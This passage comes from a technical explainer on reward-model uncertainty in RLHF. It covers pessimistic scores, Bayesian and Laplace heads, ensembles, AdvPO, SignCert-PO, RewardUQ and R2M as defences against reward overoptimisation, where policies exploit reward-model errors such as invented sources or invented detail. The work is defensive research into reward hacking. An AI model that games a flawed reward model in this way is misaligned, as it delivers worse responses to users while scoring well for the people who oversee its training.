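| Headings only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

In that last comparison, the labeller picks the invented source with probability σ(−1), or 27 per cent. When this happens, as the table shows, the head gives invented sources a positive weight, which would grow without end if Zhu and colleagues did not limit the size of the weights. The head then ranks the response with both features first, although that response is 1 point worse than the best one. More comparisons of the first two responses never correct the mistake, because both contain the invented source, so the risk stays at 27 per cent however large n becomes.

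The pessimistic score avoids the mistake. The weight on headings has a standard error of about 0.02 because 9,999 comparisons provide evidence about it. The weight on invented sources has a standard error of about 2.5, and subtracting it from the scores ranks both responses with invented sources last.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic choice falls short of the best response by at most a multiple of √(D/n). The multiple depends on how well the comparisons cover the features of the best response. The comparisons don't have to cover bad responses, because the penalty keeps the head from choosing them. In the worst case, no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. But if the comparisons had revealed nothing about headings, the penalty would have ruled out the best response too.

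The usual KL penalty is a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data probably cover. However, it penalises all movement away from the starting policy alike, whether or not the comparisons support it.

### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian head starts from a Gaussian prior, under which every weight has mean zero and variance 1/λ. Its most probable weights ŵ are those of the ordinary head with an L2 penalty, added here to the total loss. The spread of plausible weights around ŵ depends on how sharply the penalised loss curves there, which the Hessian measures:

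H = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ + λI.

The sum is the Fisher information from all the comparisons, with p and d defined as before, and λI comes from the prior. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. A developer who added the L2 penalty to the mean loss, as in the earlier pseudocode, has to use nλ instead of λ here.

Let h be the embedding of a response and h₀ the embedding of a reference response to the same prompt. Then

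mean = ŵ · (h − h₀)

s = √((h − h₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ (h − h₀))

penalised score = mean − k · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the score difference and k sets the degree of caution.

The earlier example of invented detail shows how the penalty can change the order of two responses. There, every difference vector was (1, 1), and the head learned weights of (1, 1) for detail and accuracy instead of the true (0, 2). With 1,000 such pairs, λ = 1 and k = 1, the scores relative to the reference are:

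| Response | Mean | s | Penalised score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more unit of detail, 1 more of accuracy | 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 4 more units of detail, 1 less of accuracy | 3 | 3.54 | −0.54 | −2 |

The first response's score depends only on the sum of the two weights, which the comparisons determine. The second response's score also depends on the difference between the weights, which only the prior constrains.

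The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on the prior. If λ is 100, s for the second response falls to about 0.4, and the response with invented detail ranks first again. Developers can't tell which λ is right from held-out comparisons like those in training, because none of them tests this direction. They have to choose k and λ by running best-of-n and having an independent judge rate the selected responses.

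### Uncertainty relative to a reference

The formula for s uses h − h₀ because comparisons determine only differences between scores. They never reduce the uncertainty about the weights on parts of the embedding that depend only on the prompt. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives information only about the weight on the second coordinate. As λ approaches zero, the uncertainty of either raw score grows without limit, while the uncertainty of the difference stays small.

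Raw embeddings can make the penalty almost useless for ranking. Suppose two responses have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 relative to the reference, and the shared part of the embedding adds 100 to the variance of both. Their standard deviations become 10.00 and 10.05. With k = 1, the second response should lose 0.9 points more than the first, but it loses only 0.05 more.

Subtracting the same reference from every response leaves the unpenalised ranking unchanged, but the choice of reference affects the penalties. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common embedding in the data. For best-of-n, the average embedding of the n responses is a natural choice.

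Ensembles have a similar problem, because two reward models can give the same margin for every pair and still appear to disagree if one scores every response 10 points higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, prevents this during training by adding a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several trained reward models by averaging their scores and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement. An ensemble of heads takes little extra computation because all the heads use the same embedding. An ensemble of LoRA adapters needs a separate pass through the backbone for each adapter, so scoring a response with eight adapters takes about eight times as much computation as with one.

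Linear heads make a poor ensemble unless the developer forces them to differ. Their penalised loss has a single minimum, so heads trained on the same comparisons converge to the same weights wherever they start. Giving each head a different sample of the comparisons creates some disagreement, but an L2 penalty still pulls every head's weight to zero in directions that no pair covers, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty would be lowest where it has no evidence. One remedy is to pull each head toward its own random starting weights instead of toward zero, an option that *RewardUQ* includes for its ensembles.

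Reported results for ensembles vary widely. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites Shun Zhang and others as finding that LoRA ensembles did about as well as whole-model ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while last-layer ensembles helped only a little.

### Laplace approximation on LoRA

Yang and colleagues extend the Bayesian head to LoRA weights. The score is no longer linear in the weights, so they approximate it by a straight line around the trained values. The variance of a response's score is then

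gᵀ Σ g,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights and Σ is their approximate covariance. This is the formula for the linear head with g in place of the embedding. It needs only one trained model, but the developer has to compute a gradient for every response as well as a score.

A test of the Laplace uncertainty penalty used a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When the ordinary reward model picked the best of n responses, the gold score started to fall at large n. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty, based on either the standard deviation or the variance, reduced the decline. An ensemble also did much better than the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. The reward model was tiny by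 current standards, so a better one might leave less for the penalty to correct.

### Training against the worst plausible head

In reinforcement learning, the policy can be trained against an adversary that picks the least favourable head among the plausible ones. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a method called AdvPO. Its adversary chooses weights that minimise the policy's average lead over a set of reference responses, and the result has a simple form:

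worst-case lead = ŵ · g − b√(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, M summarises the embeddings in the training data, and b sets the degree of caution.

The penalty depends on the average shift, so it is smaller than the average of separate penalties on each response. If half the responses move 5 units up an uncertain direction and the other half move 5 units down, g is zero along that direction and the penalty disappears. This avoids needless caution, but errors on individual prompts can also go unpenalised because they cancel in the average.

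Each response requires roughly D² multiplications, or about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which is very little computation compared with running a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and judged the resulting policies with GPT-4 and human labellers. The table gives AdvPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
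|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 11 | 57 |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 10 | 16 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 12.5 | 57 |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | 46.5 | 68 |

The comparison with PPO that uses the same references is the fairest test of the uncertainty penalty. On summaries, much of the lead over ordinary PPO appears to come from the references.

M has a weakness when the head is trained on comparisons, because it adds up the embeddings of single responses as if people had scored each one separately. In the example of invented detail, the amounts of detail and accuracy might vary a lot between prompts. Both directions would then appear well covered under M, even though no comparison separates them. H corrects this and is easy to compute from stored embeddings.

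### Discounting responses whose advantage could change sign

Another approach concentrates on whether each response should become more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sample a group of responses to each prompt and calculate every response's advantage A, its score minus the group average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The smallest change in the head's weights that would reverse the sign is

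Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average embedding. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, with ε set from the values of Δ in the current batch.

For example, two responses might both have an advantage of 2, with embeddings 1 and 8 units from the average. Their values of Δ are 2 and 0.25. With ε = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.75 and −1, so the advantages become 1.5 and −2. The policy still learns to produce the first response but learns to avoid the second.

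This differs from pessimism when the original advantage is negative. A response with an advantage of −2 and a distance of 8 ends up with an advantage of +2, so the policy learns to produce an unusual response that the reward model scored below average.

Ono and colleagues compared the method with several others, using larger models as the gold standard. The table gives percentage win rates against reference responses.

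| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| BSPO, which keeps the policy to familiar responses | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
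| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On instruction-following, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO also led by 1 to 3 points in two further tests on summaries. Its largest gains came when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. It added almost no time per training step, whereas AdvPO's steps took about 45 per cent longer than ordinary training's with the smallest policy. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and its gold score collapsed when that penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues also used the gold win rate to choose every method's settings, and a developer would have to use independent judgements instead.

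SignCert-PO needs no training comparisons, which is useful with a reward model from another developer, but it treats every direction in the embedding as equally uncertain. Ono and colleagues show that replacing the distance ‖h − h̄‖ with the Bayesian standard deviation s makes the method account for the data. The chance that A has the wrong sign is then Φ(−|A|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example of invented detail, with the reference in place of the group average, the head would give a 20 per cent chance that the response is worse than the reference. The chance that the head is wrong about the ordinary improvement would be practically zero.

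### A comparison on equal terms

The studies above used different models, data and amounts of tuning, but *RewardUQ* compares four methods using the same three preference datasets and benchmark, RewardBench. The methods are a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and a fine-tuned language model that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of its embedding. Its main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

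The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. On ordinary Qwen3 models, the two methods that froze the backbone did worse than the two that trained it along with the head. The frozen-backbone methods did much better on Skywork models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. A developer who wants useful uncertainty from a small head should therefore start with a backbone trained for reward modelling, if one is available.

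The measure probably underestimates the head's confidence in comparisons. It calculates an interval for each response's score and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. If the two scores share much of their uncertainty, the head's uncertainty about their order may be low even though the intervals overlap. *RewardUQ* also doesn't optimise a policy, so its ranking of the methods may not predict which one best prevents overoptimisation.

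### Retraining the head as the policy changes

A developer can retrain the head on the policy's latest responses to reduce the uncertainty instead of penalising it. The main drawback is having to collect new labels.

A few well-chosen labels can be enough to correct an overestimated margin. Suppose people compare the response with invented detail to the reference 20 times and reject it 18 times. Adding these labels to the 1,000 original comparisons lowers its margin from 3 to about −2, which is the true value. No number of comparisons like the original ones could have done this. The uncertainty s can also help find such pairs, as in active selection.

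R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), avoids collecting labels. After each policy update, it treats the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt as chosen and rejected. It then retrains the head and a small attention module that takes the policy's hidden states as input, while the reward model's backbone stays frozen. This adds little time or memory.

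This assumes that the reward model already ranks the best and worst responses correctly. If a linear head overrates invented detail, the response with the most of it may become the chosen one, and each update then widens the mistaken margin.

The results for retraining the head alone are consistent with this concern. Retraining lowered the policy's win rate on summaries from 75.3 to 66.9 per cent with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 75.2 to 67.0 per cent with another, though it gave small gains on dialogue. The full method raised the win rate on summaries to 81.6 and 81.0 per cent respectively, and improved the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 or 78.6 per cent, depending on the policy. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to information in the policy's hidden states. That information might help the reward model recognise good responses,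 but it can't replace human labels where the reward model's original preferences are wrong.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to these methods is that all heads on one frozen backbone lack whatever information its embeddings leave out. If two responses have the same embedding, each head gives both the same score and the same uncertainty, so adding more heads to the ensemble would not help.

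A head can also be confidently wrong about a feature that the embedding does contain. In the earlier length example, quality peaked at 500 words, but a head trained on responses of 100 to 300 words learned to add 0.6 points per hundred words. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that weight might be 0.022. A response of 1,000 words would then score 4.8 points above one of 200 words, with a standard deviation of only 0.18, and the penalty would need a k of about 27 to reverse the order. The standard deviation is small because the comparisons determine the slope precisely, but it doesn't include the error from treating the relationship as a straight line.

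The weak results for ensembles of last layers fit the objection, as does the poor performance of frozen methods on ordinary Qwen3 models. Ono and colleagues also prove that, to a first approximation, an advantage looks at least as secure when only changes in the head are considered as when changes in the whole reward model are, so uncertainty about the backbone can only add to the risk.

Other evidence suggests that the head still captures much of the uncertainty that matters. Ono and colleagues randomly changed all of a reward model's parameters and measured how often each response's advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Δ, which is based only on uncertainty in the head. Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty from the last layer rose as the proxy and gold rewards moved apart during PPO. This uncertainty tracked the gap better than an ensemble of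 three smaller models with separate backbones did, particularly on summaries. In both studies, though, the backbone had been trained on preferences, so a head on a backbone without that training might miss more of the uncertainty.

Using separate backbones doesn't remove the problem either, because models that learn from the same comparisons can pick up the same false pattern. Ono and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both cite a finding by Jacob Eisenstein and others that even reward models with separate pretraining could be exploited together when they agreed on the same misleading feature.

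None of these studies varies the number of backbones while holding the comparisons and the total computation fixed, which would test the objection directly. A developer can run a simpler check on a particular head by having an independent judge rate its best-of-n choices. If the responses the head overrates have larger values of s than the others, the penalty can help. Otherwise, the developer needs a different backbone or new comparisons that expose the mistake.
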